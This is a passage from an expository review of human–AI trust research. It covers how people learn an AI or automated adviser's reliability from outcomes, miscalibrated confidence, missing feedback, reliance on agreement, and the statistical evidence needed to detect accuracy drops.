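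The slow rates in the ship experiments, 0.01 to 0.04, look good by this standard because their caps are 49 to 199 outcomes. But a slow rate also makes the first impression last longer. At 0.03, the starting expectation still has 30% of the weight after 40 outcomes, and at 0.01 it has 20% after 160. The fast estimate adds false alarms. An adviser that is consistently right 75% of the time gets both answers wrong in one of every 16 successive pairs, and with the values in the ten-outcome example, the two-speed rule usually treats this as a breakdown.

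Participants' judgements also contained noise that none of the rules explained, with a standard deviation of 10 to 21 points depending on the condition. With a typical noise of 14 points, a single judgement by someone who updates at a slow rate of 0.03 is about as precise as an average of seven outcomes. Some of the noise may come from careless use of the slider rather than from people's beliefs. If the noise also affects the decision to rely on an adviser, people lose far more information to it than to slow forgetting.

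### When forgetting is sensible

The cap assumes that the adviser's hit rate stays the same. If it changes, old outcomes are misleading, and someone who weights all outcomes equally notices far too late. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time for 200 outcomes and then 60% of the time. A person who weights all outcomes equally needs another 200 before their estimate falls to 75%, while a person with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about seven. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that damages a decision aid with a long good record. In their example, an operator who weighted all outcomes equally would adapt dangerously slowly. AI advisers can also change abruptly when a developer replaces the model.

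How much forgetting is sensible depends on how fast the hit rate moves. If a hit rate near 80% drifts at random by a typical amount s after every outcome, a standard tracking method called the Kalman filter gives the best learning rate:

α²/(1 − α) = s²/0.16

A learning rate of 0.1 suits an adviser whose hit rate drifts up or down by about 4 points per outcome, which would typically move it about 40 points over a hundred outcomes. Few advisers are likely to be that unstable. A rate of 0.03 suits a drift of about 1.2 points per outcome. No single rate works well for an adviser that is steady for long periods and then changes suddenly, but switching between two rates is a reasonable compromise.

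Hutchinson and colleagues found that, despite this switching, a period of low reliability reduced participants' estimates even after the aid had recovered. A slow learning rate alone can produce this effect. At the rate of 0.04 fitted in the large-drop condition, the slow estimate would average about 41% at the end of the drop and only about 80% after 40 more ships, although the aid was back at 90%. Participants accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications, but after a period of low reliability their acceptance and their estimates diverged. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people often underestimate imperfect automation because they expected it to be perfect and so react strongly to its errors.

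People's beliefs about an adviser can also change how fast they learn. In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) asked 60 people to estimate the share of blue rings in a virtual box over 2,000 draws, while the share slowly rose and fell. Half knew the contents might change. Among people who had to drag a slider to revise their estimate, this knowledge cut the average error from 31 points to 16. Among those whose slider followed the mouse, it cut the error only from 28 to 26.

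The slider also affected how often people revised their estimates. Those with the awkward slider and no warning kept each estimate for about 40 draws on average, while those with the easy slider and a warning kept it for about five. Some of the evidence for the "if it ain't broke" rule may therefore reflect the effort of answering. Effort probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Perception of Probabilities which are Subject to Change*, a master's thesis, reports that people repeated the same estimate over long runs even when they had to enter an estimate every time.

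Long practice doesn't necessarily remove a person's biases. In *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) studied 11 people who each saw 10,000 draws from boxes whose contents changed now and then, and who earned more for accurate estimates. They changed their estimates after only 8.8% of draws. The group's median estimates were close to the truth, but some people's estimates stayed too close to 50% and others' went too far towards 0% or 100%. These biases persisted through all ten sessions. Khaw and colleagues described the biases using the same shift and slope in log odds that measure an adviser's miscalibration.

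### Too much from small samples, too little from large ones

Older research on probability judgement found that people take too little account of how much evidence they have. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described experiments with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone draws 12 chips from one bag, returning each before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. The chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%. Edwards estimated that it took two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should. If the same held for AI advisers, 83 outcomes would change people's opinions only as much as about 17 to 42 should.

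Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a different error in the 1970s. They described a hospital with about 45 births a day and another with about 15, and asked which would record more days when over 60% of the babies born were boys. More than half the respondents said the two would record about the same number. The smaller hospital would have roughly 55 such days a year and the larger one roughly 25, because small samples vary more.

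Dale Griffin and Tversky reconciled the two findings in 1992. They argued that people focus on how striking a result is and give too little weight to the number of observations behind it. If a coin is known to favour one side by 60 to 40, but not which side, three heads in three spins make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads, and 19 heads in 33 spins make it 88% likely. People were much more confident after the three spins. Similarly, someone may trust an adviser with five right answers out of five more than one with 88 out of 100, although the Wilson interval is 57% to 100% for the first record and 80% to 93% for the second.

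Most of this evidence comes from questions that describe a sample in words. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that research on judgement errors largely removed learning from its tasks, which may explain why it found people's judgement to be worse than earlier studies did. Someone who watches an adviser's answers come in sees the evidence as it arrives instead of reading a description of it.

People who gather their own evidence tend to gather little. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues let 50 students sample two buttons with unknown payoffs as often as they liked before choosing one for real money. Sampling took only time, but the median was 15 draws, or about seven per button. As a result, 78% of the students saw the rare payoff less often than its probability implied, and many never saw it. Hertwig and colleagues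 also cite work from 2002 in which people relying on such small samples tended to underestimate how variable the world is.

Fifteen checked answers are weak evidence of an adviser's reliability. Even an ideal statistician who saw 15 answers could distinguish an adviser who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time in only 71% of cases. If an adviser makes a serious mistake in one answer out of 20, a person who checks only 15 answers has a 46% chance of seeing no serious mistakes.

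The payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, against 59% for the first half. This resembles the recency effect in the ship experiments but may have a different cause. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found recency only when people could choose when to stop. If people stop as soon as the latest draws seem to favour one option, those draws will agree with the choice even if every draw had equal weight. That can't explain the ship experiments, where nobody could stop early and the latest outcome still had a large effect.

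## How quickly people learn in experiments

People can learn to correct an AI adviser's stated confidence within 50 outcomes if the pattern is strong enough. The clearest evidence is an online experiment by the cognitive scientists ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, reported in *Learning to Trust*. The 200 participants earned a fixed fee plus one cent per right answer. In each of 50 trials, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer.

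The dots didn't help participants, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was "right" on half the trials, and its confidence was the only clue to which half. Each participant worked with one of four kinds of AI.

| Kind of AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
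| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved with the standard AI even though they could have taken its confidence at face value from the start. Someone who believed every answer with confidence above 50% would have scored about 97% from the first trial. Participants instead began by believing 72% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so much of what they learned was to pay attention to the confidence. With the overconfident AI they also had to become more sceptical, and the share of its wrong answers they believed fell from 62% in the first ten trials to 19% in the last ten.

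### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers explain these results by combining two tools from earlier sections, the shift and slope in log odds and the delta rule. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's belief that the AI is right, then

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

The shift b is the participant's baseline trust, and the slope w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the participant adjusts both:

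new b = b + α × (outcome − v)

new w = w + β × (outcome − v) × ln(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α and β can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose someone starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.6, close to the averages in the experiment. When the overconfident AI says it is 90% sure, this person thinks there is an 87% chance that the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the average learning rates for that condition (α = 0.46, β = 0.05) lower b, the person's general trust, to 0.2, but lower w, the weight they give to the AI's confidence, only to 0.5. They will then give the next 90% answer a 79% chance of being right. If the answer is right, the average rates are 0.29 and 0.55, so w increases more than b, and the person gives the next 90% answer a 91% chance.

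By the last trial, the slope had risen from about 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 for everyone except those with the reversed AI. The shift had fallen from 0.6 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. For the overconfident AI, these values mean that participants started by believing any answer with more than about 25% confidence and ended up requiring about 66%, while the best cutoff was 75%. With the underconfident AI, they ended at about 29%, while the best cutoff was 25%.

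Participants had therefore found roughly the right cutoffs, and lost most of their remaining points by applying them inconsistently. An ideal observer's slope would be 8, which makes nearly every decision close to certain. The model's slope for participants was 2.8, which implies that they wavered over many answers even when the confidence was enough to decide.

The reversed AI was much harder to learn, and 44% of participants failed, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The researchers counted people as learners if they got more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. This criterion is rough, since someone with a true accuracy of 70% would miss it 23% of the time. But the groups' fitted slopes also differed. Learners reached an average slope of −2.15, which means they had learned to read the AI's confidence in reverse. Non-learners ended at almost exactly zero, which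 means they had stopped using the AI's confidence without discovering that they could reverse it. After a wrong answer, learners adjusted the slope at a rate of 0.50 and non-learners at 0.015.

### How much an ideal observer would have needed

An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time in every condition. The patterns were so strong that one outcome provided about 8 units of information for telling the standard AI from the reversed one. One outcome provides only 0.0367 units for telling an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, less than 1/200 as much.

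Even with a simple strategy, a person can learn these patterns from three outcomes on average. They wait until they have seen one right answer and one wrong one, then set a cutoff halfway between the two confidence levels on the log-odds scale. If they then believe answers on the same side of the cutoff as the right one, they can expect to judge about 95% of later answers correctly with any of the four AIs. The reversed AI is no harder to learn than the others for someone who has no expectation about whether higher confidence means an answer is more or less likely to be right.

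The efficiency of human learning is the number of outcomes an ideal observer needs divided by the number people need to do equally well. Participants scored about 87% in the last ten trials, after seeing 40 outcomes. If they needed all 40, their efficiency was at most 3/40, or about 8%. If they had already levelled off after 20, it could have been 15%.

At an efficiency of 8%, a person would need nearly 900 outcomes instead of 69 to detect that an adviser with 90% stated confidence is right only 80% of the time. But efficiency in an easy task is a poor guide to efficiency in a hard one, because when three outcomes are enough in principle, a few trials of inattention or of getting used to the task make people look very slow. Participants also had to work out what kind of pattern to look for.

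### Noticing a drop of 5 or 10 points

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied much smaller differences. They reanalysed an experiment that three of them had published earlier the same year, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each participant completed 12 scenarios. A training phase, usually of 60 trials, showed them the aid's normal hit rate, which was 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, the hit rate was 0, 5 or 10 points lower, and participants were not told. They checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had permanently dropped.

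The original analysis found that people reported larger drops earlier and more accurately, and were slower but more accurate when the aid started at 90%. The new analysis fits curves to the share of participants who had pressed the button after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. The table gives the percentages these curves imply for a participant with an average readiness to press.

| Outcomes seen | From 75%: no drop | From 75%: 5 points | From 75%: 10 points | From 90%: no drop | From 90%: 5 points | From 90%: 10 points |
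|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 5% | 14% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 40 | 7% | 21% | 49% | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 60 | 14% | 40% | 73% | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 80 | 22% | 56% | 85% | 6% | 43% | 89% |
| 100 | 31% | 68% | 91% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by a detection threshold, the drop at which half of participants would report a failure. After 100 trials, the threshold is 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for one that started at 90%. The 2.5-point threshold overstates how sensitive people were to the change, because 31% of participants using that aid would have reported a failure when nothing had changed, and a small real drop is enough to raise that to 50%. An ideal observer would need about 1,900 outcomes to detect a 2.5-point drop at the usual error rates.

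The higher threshold at 90% has a similar explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as flukes, and the low rates of false reports fit this. But the good record doesn't seem to have made people worse at telling a real drop from bad luck. With the 90% aid, they made fewer than a third as many false reports as with the 75% aid and still caught slightly more of the 10-point drops. Part of this advantage arises because a 90% aid's score varies less by chance than a 75% aid's.

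People also differed greatly in how readily they pressed the button. When an aid's reliability stayed at 75%, someone one standard deviation readier to press than average would have a 75% chance of making a false report within 100 trials, while someone one standard deviation more cautious than average would have a 6% chance.

### Efficiency for small drops

A drop from 90% to 80% is the size of difference that matters with real advisers. For that drop, the average participant had a false-report rate of 9% and a correct-report rate of 94% within 100 trials. An ideal observer who knew the normal hit rate exactly would need about 108 independent outcomes to do as well. That gives participants an efficiency of 108/100, or 1.08, which is impossible if the outcomes were independent.

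The participants' result is even harder to explain because they had to learn the normal hit rate from the training trials. With 60 to 100 of those trials and the same rate of false reports, an ideal observer would catch only about 72% to 80% of the drops. The most likely explanation is that the errors were not entirely random, and Tan and colleagues describe them as "partly stochastic". If a 90% scenario always contained ten errors in 100 trials and an 80% scenario always contained 20, chance would have little effect and participants could detect the drops by counting carefully. The curves' margins of error are also wide enough to allow an efficiency of about 0.8.

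Averaging hasty and cautious participants together gives a lower estimate of efficiency. Across the whole group, the curves imply about 17% false reports and 87% correct ones for the same drop. An ideal observer could match those rates with 53 outcomes, which puts efficiency at about one half, close to the upper end of what Edwards estimated for poker chips. For a drop from 75% to 65%, efficiency is about one third. These group figures understate what each person can do, because averaging counts differences in readiness to press the button as errors of judgement. They may still overstate performance with real advisers, whose mistakes come in random clusters.

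Either way, participants did far better than in the dot experiment. They knew which property to watch, had a baseline for comparison, and only had to report yes or no, which doesn't require a precise estimate. Participants in the ship experiments did have to give precise estimates, and their answers were very noisy.

### Stopping before the evidence is in

Participants in the scratch experiment all saw 100 outcomes, but Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, let people decide how long to watch. Twenty students in virtual-reality headsets watched a robot arm sort one object every four seconds into one of two bins. It put 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects in the correct bin. When a student felt they understood this rate, they pressed a button, and the rate then rose or fell by 25 or 50 percentage points or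 stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they felt sure of the new rate.

The students went through 27 such trials, along with ten decoys that kept them from learning the three possible rates. The robot's look, sound and movements also changed between trials, so that the students would treat it as a new robot each time.

These changes were up to ten times as large as those in the scratch experiment. At the usual error rates, six sorted objects, or 24 seconds of watching, are enough to detect a fall from 75% to 25%. Detecting a change of 25 points takes just over 20 objects, or about a minute and a half. Furuya and colleagues found that the students nonetheless made their judgements before they had enough evidence to be confident. The study had only 20 students, so it is weak evidence of how common this is, but it is consistent with Hertwig and colleagues'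 finding that people sampled each button only about seven times before choosing.

### Noticing miscalibrated confidence without help

Outside the laboratory, people usually get no warning that an adviser's confidence might be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice on their own. In the first of two experiments, 126 participants guessed whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their guess. The AI's accuracy was 70% for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

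After ten photos without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one chose correctly, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated.

This result doesn't show a failure to learn, because participants never saw an outcome, and ten outcomes would have been too few anyway. An adviser that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right 32% of the time, so seven right answers would not show that it is overconfident. An ideal observer would need about 109 answers to tell a hit rate of 70% from a stated 80% at the usual error rates.

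In the second experiment, with another 126 people, the share who correctly identified the miscalibration rose to 74% for the overconfident AI and 76% for the underconfident one. These participants learned the right answer after each of the ten photos, but the researchers had also told them beforehand whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. The improvement therefore shows mainly that people remember what they are told, though about a quarter still answered differently.

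The participants then judged 30 more photos without feedback. Miscalibration still affected their decisions, though few had noticed it in the first experiment. They adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, the calibrated AI's 57% and the underconfident AI's 40%. Working with the calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident AI by 7.2 and the underconfident AI by 6.5.

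Participants who had been warned that the AI was overconfident adopted its advice only 46% of the time, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than without the warning. They followed less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice. They trusted both its stated confidence and its answers less, although the answers were as good as before. It would have been better to subtract ten points from each stated confidence and otherwise use its advice as before.

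*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, found that people hardly notice when confidence labels mislead them. The researchers gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answer. Ten of the 20 suggestions were right. In eight puzzles, a right suggestion was labelled high confidence or a wrong one low confidence. In seven, the labels were reversed, and in the other five the label was medium.

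Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Some of this gap follows from the design, because anyone who accepts high-confidence suggestions and rejects low-confidence ones will do well when the labels fit. Participants' ratings of how useful the advice was are more revealing. On a four-point scale, these averaged 2.21 when the label fitted and 2.09 when it misled, but 2.48 when the label showed high confidence and 1.87 when it showed low confidence. The ratings depended about five times as much on how confident the AI sounded as on whether its confidence was justified.

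The procedure never showed participants the solutions, so they had little chance to discover that the high and low labels were right only eight times out of 15, hardly better than a coin toss.

### Trust, estimates and reliance

Some experiments so far measure people's estimates of how often an adviser is right, others measure how much people trust it, and others record whether people follow it. Estimates can be sensitive to differences in reliability but badly calibrated. For example, someone might think that an 80% adviser is right 60% of the time and that a 90% adviser is right 70% of the time. These estimates differ by the correct ten points, but each is twenty points too low. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates sensitivity and calibration separately, while varying how much people see of an automated aid and how noticeable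 its errors are.

People's stated trust in an automated aid can stay the same while their reliance on it changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. After giving a first answer, participants saw an automated recommendation and could change their answer. For half of them, the aid's hit rate rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, in steps of ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust every ten trials but were not told the right answers.

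Trust didn't change significantly in either group, even though the aid's accuracy went from chance to perfect in the first and from perfect to chance in the second. Reliance, measured as how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them, rose by about 10 points over the six blocks in the first group and fell by about 15 in the second. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. People's final accuracy closely followed the aid's hit rate.

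The researchers analyzed 80 of the original 139 people, excluding 59 whose first answers were too close to guessing. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar design in which stated trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Participants in that experiment made only one decision per image, after seeing the recommendation. Committing to an answer first may change how people view the advice.

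With other measures and tasks, trust can respond to reliability more strongly than reliance does. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which higher reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised reliance. In Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, participants were told to close a school if more than six inches of snow would fall. Automated forecasts were right either 70% or 90% of the time. People trusted and relied on the more accurate forecasts more, but tended to rely on them less than they should have.

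*Leaving money on the table* reports the same shortfall in a study of 127 people who used a diagnostic aid. Their accuracy fell furthest below that of an optimal strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

A simple example shows why the shortfall is larger with a better aid. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time in a two-way choice, makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's, and follows the aid in half of their disagreements. With a 70% aid, this person is right 67.5% of the time, 2.5 points less than if they always followed it. With a 90% aid, they are right 77.5% of the time, 12.5 points less than if they always followed it. To use the better aid well, they have to follow it much more often, and a rise of 10 or 15 points in reliance is not enough.

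Relying too much on a bad aid is a greater danger than relying on it too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than 70% to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid.

### Which errors people see, and when

Two equally accurate aids can make different kinds of error. Suppose that half of 100 screens have scratches and each aid makes 20 mistakes. The first raises 15 false alarms and misses five scratches, while the second raises five false alarms and misses 15 scratches. The first aid is right in 75% of its alarms and 87.5% of its all-clears, and the second aid's figures are the reverse. A person therefore has more reason to double-check the first aid's alarms and the second aid's all-clears. An ideal observer could tell the two aids apart after seeing about six mistakes, which would take about 30 outcomes.

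People's trust in a system doesn't necessarily reflect how often it gives false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* compares automated target-recognition systems that had the same overall reliability but low or high false-alarm rates, and finds no difference in trust between them. Equal trust was reasonable because the systems were equally reliable overall. It would be a mistake only if people also treated alarms and all-clears alike. Telling participants the false-alarm rate increased their trust in the systems.

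People often form a view of an AI early, so the timing of its errors matters. Fregosi and colleagues gave participants no wrong or misleadingly labelled advice on the first three puzzles, to avoid putting them off the AI. An ideal observer would weigh early and late errors equally if the AI's reliability stayed constant.

Furuya and colleagues cite research in which failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. This asymmetry can be rational. When a person is trying to tell whether an adviser is right 90% or 80% of the time, one wrong answer cancels about six right ones. But when the possibilities are 60% and 40%, right and wrong answers should count equally, and a person who still reacts more strongly to failures will underrate the adviser.

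*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into three types by how their trust changes with experience, and some of them depart from the Bayesian pattern. A model using personal characteristics predicted a person's type correctly 70% of the time.

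## When outcomes are missing, late or out of date

Without outcomes, people may not even notice that an adviser is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

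In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers told some groups the right answer after each conversation and never told the others. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

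| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their own answer | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of their own answer | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students, sure and correct | yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, sure and correct | no | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: 140 people online, GPT-5 as adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | |
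| 4: 123 people online, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | |

The third experiment gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, participants followed the adviser with the perfect record far more often than the one that had never been right. Without feedback, they followed the one that had never been right slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance. The fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. Two thirds of those who had feedback and the adviser with the perfect record gave up their right answer for its first wrong one, because they had learned that it was good.

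Another 217 students in that experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. They followed it less often, but the pattern was similar: 25% against 6% with feedback, and 19% against 16% without it.

Participants' trust started high, and outcomes mostly lowered it. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in their first conversation, before it had any record, 83% adopted its answer. After four right answers, 90% did, but the rise was not significant. Initial trust also depends on the person. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) finds that, before seeing any outcomes, people who scored one unit higher on a measure of general trust in automation expected an AI's accuracy to be about 8 points higher. Without outcomes, people have little reason to revise that expectation.

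Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the first conversations of experiments 1 and 2, the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But resisting a false claim didn't make participants warier of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

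Four outcomes are enough to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is never right, but they barely help to tell a 90% accurate adviser from an 80% accurate one. The 90% adviser gets all four right 66% of the time and the 80% adviser 41% of the time, so a perfect score raises the probability that the adviser is the better one only from 50% to 62%. The experiments therefore can't show how well people learn realistic differences in accuracy when they see outcomes.

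These results are more informative about people who see no outcomes. Someone who, after four conversations, can't tell an adviser that is always right from one that is never right won't be able to tell 90% accuracy from 80%. Hundreds of conversations over several months might be different. The design also removed a clue that people normally have. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, so participants couldn't use agreement to judge its quality.

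### Research without feedback

Berger and colleagues cite a survey by Lai and colleagues in which only 6 of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI gave outcome feedback. For each condition in their own set of 74 studies, Berger and colleagues compared the person and the AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. The pair did an estimated 0.12 standard deviations better than the stronger partner with feedback and 0.17 worse without it, though neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

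The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Pairs with explanations and feedback did 0.30 standard deviations better than the stronger partner, while pairs with explanations alone did 0.31 worse. This may be because explanations make wrong answers more convincing too, and people need outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. The evidence is thin because only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random. The studies that offered feedback may therefore have differed in other ways.

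Long exposure to an AI doesn't make up for missing outcomes. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 people. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. They never learned anyone's true age. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first estimates pointed to the right answer 62% of the time and their final ones 66%, so they would have done much better if they had always followed the AI. Neither their accuracy nor the way they revised their estimates changed noticeably over the session.

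At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and told the other half nothing about its accuracy. At the end, they asked how often the AI had been right. The uninformed group said 67% on average, but individual guesses missed the true figure by an average of 18 points. The informed group still said 68% on average, and typically missed by 14 points. Their final estimates were no more accurate than the uninformed group's.

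### Agreement as an answer key

People who can't see the truth can still see whether the AI agrees with them. For yes-or-no questions this is a real clue. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 90% of the time on 66%. The ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a four-point difference in agreement, and the number of questions needed to detect the difference rises from 83 to about 900.

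Here the person checks the AI's answers against their own opinion, which is sometimes wrong. The same formula applies to any other imperfect source, such as an unreliable website.

| How often the key is right | Questions needed to tell 80% from 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83 |
| 95% | 120 |
| 90% | 171 |
| 80% | 359 |
| 70% | 896 |
| 60% | 3,795 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

These counts assume that the person knows how accurate the answer key is. Suppose someone uses their own answers as the key and believes they are right 70% of the time, but is really right 65% of the time. They will agree with an adviser that is 90% accurate on 62% of questions, and conclude that it is only 80% accurate.

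*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes that people improve on simply counting agreement by giving it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. This works if they are usually right when they feel sure, since an answer key that is right 95% of the time is almost as good as a perfect one. But when Jones and colleagues asked tricky questions, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. An answer key that is right only 55% of the time would require about 15,000 questions.

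In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four recorded voices. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their errors were independent of the participant's. Over 100 trials with each adviser, the more accurate ones came to influence participants more, even among the half who received no feedback. The researchers found no reliable difference between participants with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

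Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when an adviser shares the person's mistakes. In a second experiment, one adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants on only 60% of trials, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed on 80%. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy. Yet participants were right about 92% of the time, by design, when the more accurate adviser agreed with them, and about 69% of the time when the other did, no better than without advice. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more, but agreement still raised it.

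People and real AI systems are likely to share some mistakes. In the experiment with faces, people and the AI agreed on 62.5% of photographs, while independent errors would have produced about 56% agreement. Both probably misjudge some of the same faces, such as a 25-year-old who looks 18. Putting the observed agreement into the formula would give the AI an accuracy of 103%. Even without this bias, estimating the AI's accuracy from agreements over all 160 faces would have left a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3 when using the true ages.

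In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), people chose between two advisers after practising with each. On the dots task, after 60 trials per adviser without feedback, participants picked an adviser who was right 80% of the time over one who was right 60% of the time in 57% of choices. Someone who counted how often each adviser agreed with them, and chose the one who agreed more, would have picked the more accurate adviser about 83% of the time.

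On questions about historical dates, with 15 practice questions per adviser, participants picked the better adviser 67% of the time with feedback and 45% without it, which is no better than chance. Without feedback, an adviser's agreement with participants' own answers was a weak guide, because participants were right on only 59% of the questions. After 15 questions, the better adviser would be ahead on agreement only about 58% of the time, compared with about 90% for right answers.

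Participants choosing between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one split about evenly without feedback, but chose the accurate one 83% of the time with feedback. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, by Lu and Yin, similarly found that when people knew little about a model's performance, its agreement with them on questions they felt sure about affected how much they relied on it.

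### Checking only the doubtful answers

People who can check an AI's answers seldom pick them at random. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to rely less on the AI, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking doubtful answers helps catch mistakes, but the results give a distorted picture of the AI's reliability.

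Suppose an AI adviser gives 100 answers and 80 are right. The user doubts 30 of the 100, and 18 of those are right, as are 62 of the other 70. If the user checks only the answers they doubt, they will see 60% accuracy instead of the true 80%, and checking more doubtful answers will make them more confident in the wrong figure.

The user can correct this by also checking a few of the plausible answers and weighting each group's result by its share of the answers. If the user checks ten of the other 70, chosen at random, and finds nine right, the estimate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%. These 40 checks give about as precise an estimate as just under 30 random ones, but they also catch every error among the doubtful answers.

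People also commonly check an AI's answer because they disagree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Suppose again that a person is right 70% of the time and an adviser is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 38 questions out of 100, and the adviser is right on 24 of those. Someone who checks only disagreements sees the adviser get 63% right, rather than 80%. They correctly learn that the adviser is better than they are, since it is right 24 times and they are right 14 times, but they never discover the six mistakes that both of them made.

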